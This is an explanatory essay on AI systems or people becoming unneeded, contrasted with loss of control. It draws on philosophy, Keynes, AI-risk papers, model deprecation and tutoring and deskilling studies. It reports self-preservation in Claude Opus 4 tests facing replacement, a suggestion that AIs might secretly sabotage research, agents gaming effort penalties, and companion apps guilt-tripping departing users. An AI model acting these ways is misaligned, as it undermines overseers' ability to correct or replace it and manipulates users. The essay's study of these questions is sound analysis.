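# Becoming unneeded as an AI failure: loss of purpose compared with loss of control

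## What it means to be unneeded

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do exactly what people asked and still leave a problem, because its success can make the system itself or people unneeded. The system may have finished its task and still be running, or machines may now do what others used to rely on people for. Both conditions differ from loss of control, the more familiar worry that people will become unable to stop, correct or direct AI systems. Writing on the subject is scattered across economics, philosophy, psychology and research on AI risk, and much of it predates current AI technology.

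### A relation with three places

Being unneeded is a relation between three things: who or what is unneeded, who doesn't need them, and the end they aren't needed for. Someone or something is unneeded for an end when that end would come about at least as well without them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that many statements about need are short for "A needs X in order to Y". Speakers drop the last part when the context supplies it. If somebody says that Mary needs a hat, we can ask what for, and the answer, to avoid sunburn, tells us something new. We can ask the same question when somebody says that a person or a machine is not needed.

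A hypothetical town hands its waterworks to an AI system. In one version, the AI fixes the leaks and replaces the weak joints until the pipes are so sound that the town no longer needs the AI. In the other, the AI runs the pumps and treatment tanks so well, year after year, that the town no longer needs its engineers.

The worry about AI therefore covers two cases. In the repair version, people stop needing an AI system. This may simply be a success, and trouble arises only from what the system does next or from other things the town has come to rely on it for. In the running version, an AI system causes people to become unneeded, mostly by other people. The residents no longer need the engineers for clean water, but they may still need them to explain at a public meeting why the water rates have gone up, and the engineers' children still need them as parents. Both cases can occur at once,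 since pipes that never leak leave no work for either the AI or the engineers.

Because the definition says "no worse", whether someone is unneeded depends on what else is available. The engineers are unneeded for clean water as long as the AI keeps working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates dispositional needs, which people have in general (everybody needs sleep), from occurrent needs, which are unmet right now (this person has been awake for twenty-four hours). A town always has a dispositional need for a competent person or system to run its water supply. Nobody notices that need while the AI meets it, but it becomes occurrent when the AI stops.

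The definition also applies differently to individuals and groups. If either of two night-shift engineers could cover for the other, each is unneeded, yet the town cannot spare both. So "no particular person is needed" does not imply "people are not needed". The reverse inference also fails, because a group may be unneeded for one end while some of its members are still needed for another.

A person can be unneeded and still be useful. If an engineer catches a fault in a water supply one second before an AI would have caught it, she has protected the supply, even though it would have been safe without her.

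### Failure modes, and meeting the specification

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a "failure mode" as the "manner in which failure occurs", such as a valve not opening, an engine not starting or a software timer running out too early. American military reliability programmes formalised the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. According to IEEE's *Failure Modes*, they required contractors to list every failure mode they could anticipate in the components of a weapons system. Reliability analysts in aerospace, car-making and semiconductors still record how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, how probable it is and how it would affect the larger assembly.

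Whether becoming unneeded counts as failure depends on how failure is defined, and the standard definitions differ. Electropedia defines it as "loss of ability to perform as required", which leaves open who sets the requirements. *Failure (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, includes a narrower definition from the International Council on Systems Engineering, under which a part fails when it does not perform as its specification requires. By that definition, a system that meets its specification has not failed, whatever its users think of it.

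Engineers know this is too narrow for judging a whole product, and they have a second test. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes both. Verification checks the product against each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. Validation checks whether the product achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment and meets the expectations of the customer and other stakeholders. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats the two questions that the software engineer Barry Boehm used in 1984 to explain the difference: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

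NASA's *Product Validation* describes how a system can pass verification and then prove unsuitable at a critical stage of validation. The consequences range from rework and renegotiation to cancellation of the project. NASA advises settling early how people will operate the system and continuing to talk to them while the design is still cheap to change. In the waterworks, the specification might set pressure and purity but omit that the night staff cannot read the control screen. The AI would then meet every written requirement and still be unsuitable for the people who have to work with it.

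The running version is harder to classify because it might also pass validation. Suppose the council wanted cheap, clean water and got it. Validation compares a product with people's stated expectations, and probably nobody stated that the town should still have residents who understand its water supply, or that the engineers should have something to do. NASA counts "other interested parties" as stakeholders, so people doing a thorough validation could have asked the engineers. But validation happens during development and at delivery, and the engineers become unneeded afterwards, as the system works well for years.

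Calling this a failure mode extends an engineering term from the machine to the whole arrangement of machine and people. The extension is useful because asking in advance how a thing could go wrong applies to both. But according to Electropedia, one can identify a failure mode by the function lost, and in the version where the waterworks keeps running, it has lost no function. A sceptic can fairly reply that nothing has failed and that a few engineers need new jobs, as lamplighters once did. Answering the sceptic requires an account of what people lose when others stop needing them, which the word "function" does not describe.

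### Function and purpose in life

The function of a tool or system is what it is for. A designer makes a valve to shut off water, and that is its function. If the town removes the valve because the new pipes do not need one, nothing bad has happened to the valve.

An engineer has a function too, in the limited sense that her job exists for a reason. She has a purpose in life when she has ends worth pursuing that depend on her own effort, and loss of purpose means no longer having such ends. A person can have either a function or a purpose without the other. An engineer who loses her job may spend her days on a choir that would collapse without her, while a colleague who keeps his may find the work pointless.

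Philosophers who write about meaning in life mostly mean the second idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, a large majority of them take meaning to be a positive final value that a person's life can have. A final value is one that counts for its own sake. Being needed seems to be valuable only as a means, as when the engineer matters to the town because of the water. So being unneeded does not by itself imply that a person's life lacks meaning or purpose. That conclusion requires a further premise, and there are at least two candidates. One is that many ends are worth pursuing only because somebody depends on the result. The other is that human nature makes being unneeded harmful to people.

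A dispute about the word "need" bears on that second premise. The political philosopher Brian Barry held that need is always derivative, so the only interesting questions concern the ends for which people need things. David Wiggins replied that some needs are categorical, meaning that they are for things people must have to escape harm. He thought that asking what such things are for misses the point, like asking why a baby needs a clean nappy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both positions without choosing between them. On Barry's view, "people will be unneeded" is alarming only once somebody names the end and shows that it matters, but if Wiggins is right, being needed might itself be one of the things people must have.

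The Dalai Lama and Arthur Brooks, then president of the American Enterprise Institute, made roughly that argument in a November 2016 *New York Times* article. Big Think's *The Dalai Lama puts his finger on why the US is so angry* quotes their claim that "We all need to be needed", and US Partnership on Mobility from Poverty's *The Dalai Lama and Arthur Brooks on the need to feel needed* (2016) summarises their argument that prosperous countries suffer from deep anxiety because joblessness and isolation leave growing numbers of people feeling useless. This claim is about how people feel, which may not match how much others need them. A person can feel unneeded while several others depend on her, or indispensable in a job that nobody would miss.

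Work on AI can also blur the difference between feeling that one's actions matter and their actually mattering. In *The Real Threat of AI*, the philosopher Kreuder (2022) imagines an "Underwhelming Utopia" in which AI is powerful, safe and controlled by scrupulous people. Disease and scarcity are gone, science is complete, and any novel a person might write resembles one a machine has already written. Kreuder thinks this world lacks purpose. He draws on Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that supplies whatever pleasant experiences one likes, which most people say they would refuse. The usual lesson is that feelings are not enough for a good life. Yet Kreuder explains purpose as the *feeling* that one's actions matter and are worth doing, which Nozick's machine could presumably supply. His case would be stronger if he argued that the utopia lacks actions that do matter.

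### Keynes, Joy and the lack of a common name

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930) gave the question its best-known early form. The economist John Maynard Keynes published the essay during the slump, but he was writing about the long run. He expected the standard of living in progressive countries to be four to eight times as high a century later. He considered "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, a temporary phase of maladjustment. He was troubled by what would follow the adjustment.

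Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may be insatiable, but absolute needs can be met, and meeting them would solve the "economic problem" of subsistence. Assuming no important wars and no important growth in population, Keynes thought that this might happen, or at least come within sight, within a hundred years. In that event, he wrote, "mankind will be deprived of its traditional purpose". He held that nature evolved human impulses for the purpose of solving the economic problem, so by "purpose" he means something close to a function. He did not think that losing it must make life worthless. Later in the essay he mocks "purposiveness", the habit of caring more about the remote results of an action than about the action itself, by describing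 a man who loves only his cat's kittens' kittens. He thought that people freed from necessity could value ends above means.

Keynes nonetheless expected the change to be painful, even a general "nervous breakdown". His evidence was thin. He cited the bored wives of wealthy men and his impression that most rich people with "no associations or duties or ties" had failed to use their freedom well. Those people had lost their ties as well as their economic necessity, so the observation cannot show which loss did the damage. He proposed the fifteen-hour week to ease the change by sharing out the remaining work among people who would be discontented without any, though readers often remember it as a promise of leisure. Nothing like it has arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the later gains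 in productivity. This counts against Keynes's forecast but does not answer his question about what people would do if it came true.

Keynes also expected some people to escape need before others. He wrote that it would remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it had ceased to be reasonable for oneself. So a person who has all she wants may still be needed by someone who has too little.

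Seventy years later, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) applied the question to intelligent machines. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was unsettled by a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people and describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the machines make their own decisions and humanity is at their mercy. In the second, humans keep control, but a small elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anybody's work, so the mass of people is "superfluous". A ruthless elite might kill them, while a kinder one might reduce the birth rate until they died out, or keep them comfortable, occupied with hobbies and psychologically altered so that they could bear lives without purpose.

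Joy learned only on turning the page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. He called Kaczynski criminally insane but still saw "some merit in the reasoning". Being unneeded is separate from loss of control in the passage, since the masses are superfluous in a world where humans remain in charge. Kaczynski also specifies who doesn't need them and for what, which discussions of AI and work tend to leave out. The elite doesn't need the masses for its own ends, and most of the horror comes from the elite's power over them.

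Despite his title, Joy said little about this half of the passage. He mainly feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines would copy themselves out of control and end the species, and he proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work. He says little more about purpose than a remark near the end that people need "meaningful challenges and sufficient scope in our lives". In reply, Brown and Duguid recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts foresaw a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. This history is a reason to distrust Joy's dates and probabilities, but it is a weaker objection to a conditional claim about what would follow if machines did all the work.

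The idea still has no founding paper and no agreed name. Kaczynski wrote of superfluous people and Kreuder of an underwhelming utopia. An essay from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, reprinted as Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, calls the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". These authors do not all mean the same loss. Kreuder describes people who could still write a good novel but see no reason to, whereas the UMass Boston essay describes people who hand their everyday judgements to algorithms and gradually become unable to make them.

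## When an AI system finishes its task

An AI system can lose its function in three ways. It can complete a task that has an end, as in the version of the waterworks where the pipes no longer leak. Another system can replace it by doing the same job better or more cheaply. Or it can begin to doubt its goal and stop pursuing it, even though people may need it as much as before.

### Goals that can be finished

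Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, explained what makes a goal finishable in *Task (AI goal)*, an article on the online reference site Arbital. The article defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by acting on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, because more effort always brings a better result.

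The limit on effort is the hardest to secure. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it pours in water until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick's goal is worth 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. Although this goal involves only one cauldron, a deadline and a top score that a few buckets should reach, more work always helps a broomstick that maximises expected utility. Such a broomstick weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the plan with the highest total. Since the only values are 1 and 0, a plan's expected utility equals the probability that the cauldron is full enough by one o'clock. That probability never reaches exactly 1, because a camera may be faulty or a memory corrupt, so each extra bucket raises it slightly.

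Arbital's remedy is to change the broomstick's rule for choosing a plan. Any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 becomes acceptable, so the broomstick can find one, carry it out and do nothing more. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. As *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) explains, a satisficing agent stops searching once it finds an action whose quality exceeds a set level. Yudkowsky thinks the new rule makes the goal a task, but he lists problems it does not solve. The rule permits flooding the workshop, since that also fills the cauldron, and it does not limit what the broomstick does after one o'clock. A process inside the system, such as one that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible", may also have no stopping point.

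Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* applies the idea to a whole artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle a wide range of problems. A task-directed AGI follows a series of limited orders from people, whereas what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "Sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own. A task-directed AGI can check with its users when an order is ambiguous, and it needs only enough power for the current task. Its designers might have to describe how to cure cancer without killing the patients, which is hard, but they would not have to describe everything that people value. The disadvantage is moral hazard, since the people who give the orders may be tempted to misuse the system for as long as they use it.

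A system that finishes each order leaves people to choose the next one, so they are still needed for at least that. A critic in the discussion attached to the Arbital entry doubts that this could last. The critic argues that consulting people on every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical, and that a system could instead predict what they would have ordered and act on the prediction. Once AI surpassed people at everything, in the critic's view, there would be no reason to involve actual people at all. The reply was that a cautious system that makes a burrito on request is probably much easier to build than one that correctly predicts what people would think of the burrito's long-term effects. Even if so, it is unclear how long people would keep giving the orders once the predictions became accurate and easy to make.

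### Why an agent may carry on after it has succeeded

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call the broomstick's behaviour "entrenchment", which happens when an AI has reached its goal but keeps spending resources to become more certain that it has. They derive this from three assumptions. The AI maximises expected utility. It assigns a positive probability to every possible event, so it is never certain of success. It values only reaching *at least* its goal, so it loses nothing by overshooting.

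Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. It makes a million and is 99.999% confident that it has succeeded. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, its expected utility is 0.99999, and further action can raise that by at most 0.00001. If further effort doesn't reduce its utility, the AI continues for even that tiny gain, by making more paperclips, counting them again or checking its counting equipment. They expect this to drain resources until the AI competes with humanity for them.

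The result changes if the AI is penalized for effort. Suppose that each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises the AI's confidence from 0.99999 to 0.999999, a gain of 0.000009, and the second gains only 0.0000009. If the penalty for a recount is 0.000001 on the same scale, the AI makes the first and skips the second. If the penalty for every further step is more than 0.00001, it stops at once. The general rule, which *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) applies to planning, is that an agent stops when the gain from further work no longer exceeds the penalty for it.

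People rarely recount a drawer of paperclips five times, because they have other things to do. An agent with a single goal has no other use for its time once it has reached that goal, so its designers would have to add a penalty for repeated checking to the goal. Such a penalty helps, but it doesn't fully prevent needless recounting.

Designers have to set the penalty for each step in proportion to the value of success. If the penalty is one billionth per step, a ceiling of 0.00001 still allows up to ten thousand further steps. If they set the penalty too high, the agent gives up before it has done the job. They also have to measure the right thing, because an agent penalized for its own computing time might hand the work to another machine. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a post on an online forum, argues that however designers specify a penalty for thinking, some of the agent's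 best available strategies will probably dodge or game it. The post adds that even a crude penalty can make such evasion less likely if it gets the agent to search less hard from the start.

Penalising effort also doesn't limit harm, since locking people out of the storeroom so that nobody can take a paperclip might be the precaution that takes the least effort. The system's restraint may not last either. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that a satisficing agent may build a maximising one, since that could also be a good enough way to reach its goal.

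Changing the goal can reduce entrenchment without removing it. An AI whose goal is to make *exactly* a thousand paperclips has no reason to make spares, but as Goldstein and Robinson note, it may still keep recounting them. They think goals with a deadline, such as making a thousand paperclips before 2024, may be especially resistant to entrenchment, because nothing done after the deadline can help. An AI that is unsure of the date could still entrench itself.

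The argument is sound for an agent that meets all three assumptions. Real systems may or may not resemble that agent, and the argument's relevance to them depends mostly on the assumption that they maximise expected utility.

### When an AI that runs everything stops

An AI that stops can also cause harm if people have come to rely on it. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider the extreme case in which a "singleton", a single AI that governs the world, halts.

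They describe three kinds of cause. The first is a technical fault. A decaying atom might flip a bit in the description of the AI's goal, or an AI that rewrites its own code might add errors with each version. An AI might also lose control of its surroundings while it restarts. The second is that the AI has finished what its designers built it to do. The third is a philosophical problem that leads the AI to abandon its goal.

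If a singleton halts, everything it controls stops as well. Turchin and Denkenberger give critical infrastructure, brain implants and protection against other AIs as examples. They think it would be even worse if some machines kept running without supervision, because military drones could then start wars. A halt is more dangerous when the singleton is more advanced.

Surprisingly, an AI system can also endanger people by completing its task. Suppose people tell an AI to eradicate a disease, and it takes over the power stations and hospitals to do so. Once the disease is gone, the AI has no reason to keep the power stations running, but people now depend on it for electricity, which they never mentioned in its instructions.

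Turchin and Denkenberger write that late-stage halting "seems to be a low-probability event". They therefore expect the danger from AI to peak between the first self-improving system and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power, and to fall after that. They give no numerical estimate and leave the relative probabilities of the various risks to future work. They hope that a superhuman AI would design ways to recover from most faults, such as a safe mode. A less centralised AI, built more like the internet, might resist faults better, though they think it would be more prone to wars between AIs.

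Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can decide for *every* program whether it will stop. As part of their case, they cite this result as showing that nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether or when an AI will halt, which is more than Turing proved. Programmers can prove that many particular programs stop, or that they don't. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely a given AI is to halt.

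### Doubt about the goal

Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI halting for philosophical reasons as loss of the "meaning of life". David Hume observed that facts about how the world is do not prove how it ought to be. An AI might reason from this that nothing it observes can prove its goal correct, conclude that the goal is arbitrary, and halt. Turchin and Denkenberger think this is especially likely in a system that can modify its goals, such as one designed to work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence.

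They list other ideas that could have the same effect. An AI might find that its goals contradict each other. It might decide that the universe already contains infinite value, so that no action changes the total. It might doubt that it exists.

Going from "my goal is arbitrary" to halting requires the further premise that a system should act only on goals it can justify. If no goal can be proved correct, the goal of stopping can't be either, and an AI that doesn't demand proof can accept Hume's point and carry on. Humans provide some evidence that learning a goal has an accidental origin doesn't usually weaken it. The legal scholar Peter Salib, writing on a different question in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), observes that people now know natural selection gave them their goals. They still eat, and they haven't started putting the spread of their genes first.

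A system is more likely to doubt its goal if its designers told it to pursue whatever is truly good. It would treat its current goal as a provisional answer to the question of what is good, so an argument that the question has no right answer could change what it does next. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because an AI that is able to correct a bad goal could also reason itself into abandoning a good one.

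### Whether an AI would build its own replacement

A system can also lose its function because a better one arrives. Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to. Writers on AI risk usually assume that it would, since greater ability helps with nearly any goal. When Salib writes that an AI "wants" or "fears" something, he means only that it would act as if it did.

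He applies the usual case for AI risk to the AI itself. If a more capable system with different goals is dangerous to people, it is also dangerous to a less capable AI for the same reasons. The two systems would compete for resources, and the stronger would probably win.

An AI could try to avoid this by giving its successor the same goal. Salib replies that training doesn't reliably produce the goal that designers reward, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might likewise have learned to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same reward learned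 to value casting it. The successor might then be a failure by the first AI's standards even if it made more paperclips.

What an AI would do therefore depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so, and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib works through all six possible orders. He thinks an AI will most likely recognise the risk first, learn to improve itself second and solve alignment last, because he considers recognising the risk the easiest problem and alignment the hardest. Such an AI would put off improving itself until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

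This is an argument against building a successor with the wrong goals, not against becoming unneeded. Salib concedes in a footnote that an AI might accept replacement "gladly" if the new system were perfectly aligned with its priorities. Whether it would accept then depends largely on whether it wants paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, or wants to make them itself. Salib expects the latter, because training rewards a system for what it does and not for what others do. But by his own account, many different goals fit the same history of rewards, and one of them is simply wanting more paperclips.

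Salib also assumes that an AI can keep its place by declining to improve itself. He acknowledges elsewhere that people will probably stop running old versions once they have better ones, and he suggests that AIs might respond by secretly sabotaging human research. An AI that expects to be replaced whatever it does could instead help build its successor and try to pass on its goals, so the incentive could favour self-improvement. Salib shows that self-improvement is risky for the AI, but not that it is usually riskier than being replaced by a system the AI had no part in making.

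### What happens to superseded models

For now, companies decide when to retire a model, and they do so often. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the retirement dates of its Claude models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, which has 5 August 2025 in its version name, on 5 August 2026. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to be retired on 22 January 2027. Programs that call a retired model receive an error message.

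That is a small version of the halting problem Turchin and Denkenberger describe, except that companies give notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source software moves off retired models, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews. The study classifies migrations that developers make only after the shutdown as "reactive".

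A model that has a better successor may still be needed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) discusses the Keep4o movement, which followed OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. People who use one model for a long time develop habits and expectations that may not carry over to its replacement. A newer model can make an older one unneeded for answering questions but still be a poor substitute for someone who relied on the older model's manner.

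Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, responds to several such problems. The company committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and Anthropic could use them to run a model again. The company also said it would interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and record any preferences the model expresses, though it did not promise to act on them. It said it cannot keep every model in service because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

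Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models: safety, users who value a particular model, research on past models and, "most speculatively", the welfare of the models themselves. The safety concern came from tests in fictional scenarios, where Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, it engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Salib's argument predicts the sensitivity to the successor's values, but the tests don't confirm his explanation, because a model trained on human writing might also behave this way by imitating the many stories in which a machine resists being switched off.

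Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company kept it available to paying users and, on request, to developers. In its interview, the model described itself as "at peace" with retirement and expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. The company made no similar promise for other models. The title of The Decoder's article on the decision, *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, reflects the sceptics' view.

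Unlike a valve, an AI system might have interests that retirement could harm, though Anthropic says it is uncertain about this. The interviews can't settle the question. In *Fable and Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) warns that what models say about their inner life depends heavily on the setting. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, he observes that Claude Opus 4.7 responds to questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to respond.

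Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models are often strongly averse to their retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Training is a simpler explanation, since Anthropic says it deals with the problem partly by training models to relate to retirement more positively. Such training could change what a model prefers or only what it says, and its answers would look the same either way. Given this uncertainty, keeping the weights is a reasonable precaution, because it costs little and makes it possible to run the model again if better evidence appears.

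### When becoming unneeded is a success

Leaving aside any interests of its own, an AI that becomes unneeded is a plain success if it stops, nothing depends on it continuing, and people can still do what they need to do. For example, once a disease no longer exists, an AI that planned the vaccination campaign has to stop looking for ever more certain proof that the last case is gone. Any copies or other programs it started have to stop too, because its work continues if they keep testing the whole population after it switches itself off.

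People also need to know what else the system was doing. If hospitals began using its forecasts to order supplies, they rely on it for something unrelated to the disease and need a replacement before it is shut down. These uses are easier to find while the system is still running, for example by switching it off for a day and seeing what stops working.

Finally, doctors must be able to recognise the disease if it returns and organise a response, with or without another machine. This condition is the most likely to fail unnoticed, because people who rely on a system can lose a skill long before the system stops.

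## Systems that keep people dependent and systems meant to become unneeded

A tutor succeeds by becoming unneeded. If a pupil still can't add fractions without her tutor after a year of lessons, the lessons have gone badly, even if the two of them got many sums right together. Driving instructors and physiotherapists work towards the same outcome. A company whose app earns money while people chat has the opposite interest, because it loses income when a user finds she no longer needs the app.

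### Fading, and who gains from it

Teachers call the gradual withdrawal of help "fading". A tutor might begin by adding two fractions while the pupil watches. Next the pupil does the last step herself, then everything but the first step, until the tutor only checks the answer. If the pupil gets stuck, the tutor gives the smallest hint that lets her continue, and withdraws again once she has managed a few sums alone. The timing matters because the pupil is left guessing if help stops too early and learns to wait for hints if it goes on too long.

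This conflict of interest is older than AI. A human tutor who charges by the hour also loses money when the pupil learns. Exams limit the problem because parents can see whether the lessons worked and recommend the tutor to others, but chatbot users have no equivalent exam.

The way a company charges affects how much it gains from users' dependence. Advertising income grows with the time people spend in an app. With a flat monthly subscription, the company gains by keeping subscribers but has to pay for the computing power each message uses, so it profits most from people who subscribe for years and rarely send messages. A school could reverse the incentive by paying a tutoring company based on pupils' results in exams they sit without the tutor.

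Researchers can test whether a system has taught people something or made them dependent by taking it away and seeing how they manage. They have done this with pupils and doctors.

### Pupils who lost their chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, report a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The school had placed pupils in classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with few restrictions. The rest had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Those instructions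 also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

During practice, pupils with textbooks scored 0.28 out of 1 on average. GPT Base raised this by 0.137 (48%), and GPT Tutor raised it by 0.361 (127%). In the exam, which pupils took alone, the textbook classes averaged 0.32. Pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 0.054 (17%) lower, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the textbook classes.

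Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used GPT Base as a crutch. The message they sent it most often was "What is the answer?" Its mistakes might also have misled them, since it gave the right answer only about half the time, but the harm was not significantly larger on problems where it most often reasoned wrongly. Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

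The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial measured how much pupils learned in one sitting, not whether they lost a skill they already had. Practice marks also counted towards final grades, which gave pupils a reason to copy answers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a more accurate model might either teach better or make pupils more likely to rely on it. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the solutions and withheld them from pupils, so we can't tell from the trial which change prevented the harm. The trial also didn't test fading, because GPT Tutor followed the same rules in every session and then pupils lost its help all at once.

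Later experiments have had mixed results. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better with AI help, but once it was removed they did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and don't get the experience of working through difficulties.

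The survey *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a result that conflicts with the Turkish one. On an exam that rewarded good performance and was taken without AI, students who had used an unrestricted AI tutor scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had used none. Restricted access raised scores by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. So protecting learning doesn't always depend on withholding answers. Students may learn from a full solution if they want to understand it, but may copy it if they just want to finish.

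AI can also teach about as well as a person. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring over two months in summer 2026, using preparation for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent, defined as a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, found that 165 British pupils did at least as well with an AI tutor as with human ones, although expert tutors checked each of the AI's messages before pupils saw it. However, *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), a trial by Chen, Judicke and colleagues, found that an AI tutor improved the homework of students learning mathematical proof but had no significant effect on their exams.

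### Endoscopists working without AI

Unlike the pupils, who were still learning, experienced doctors already have a skill they could lose. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked suspicious growths on the screen and was switched on only on some days. The researchers compared the colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000, performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%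 (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

On days when the AI was active, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. Anyone comparing only the examinations done after the AI was introduced would conclude that it raised detection by about three percentage points, but the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. A system that makes people worse at working alone looks more useful when researchers compare the same people working with and without it.

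The evidence for deskilling is still weak, because the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been seeing different kinds of patients. The fall in the adenoma detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

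Three months is also a short time, and this software has little in common with a chatbot. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, as "a reassuring signal" that doctors can keep learning while using such software. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in a random order.

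### Apps that answer a goodbye

Neither the school nor the clinics tried to stop anyone from putting the AI aside. Some companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six of these apps by holding short conversations, saying goodbye and classifying 200 replies from each. In five apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

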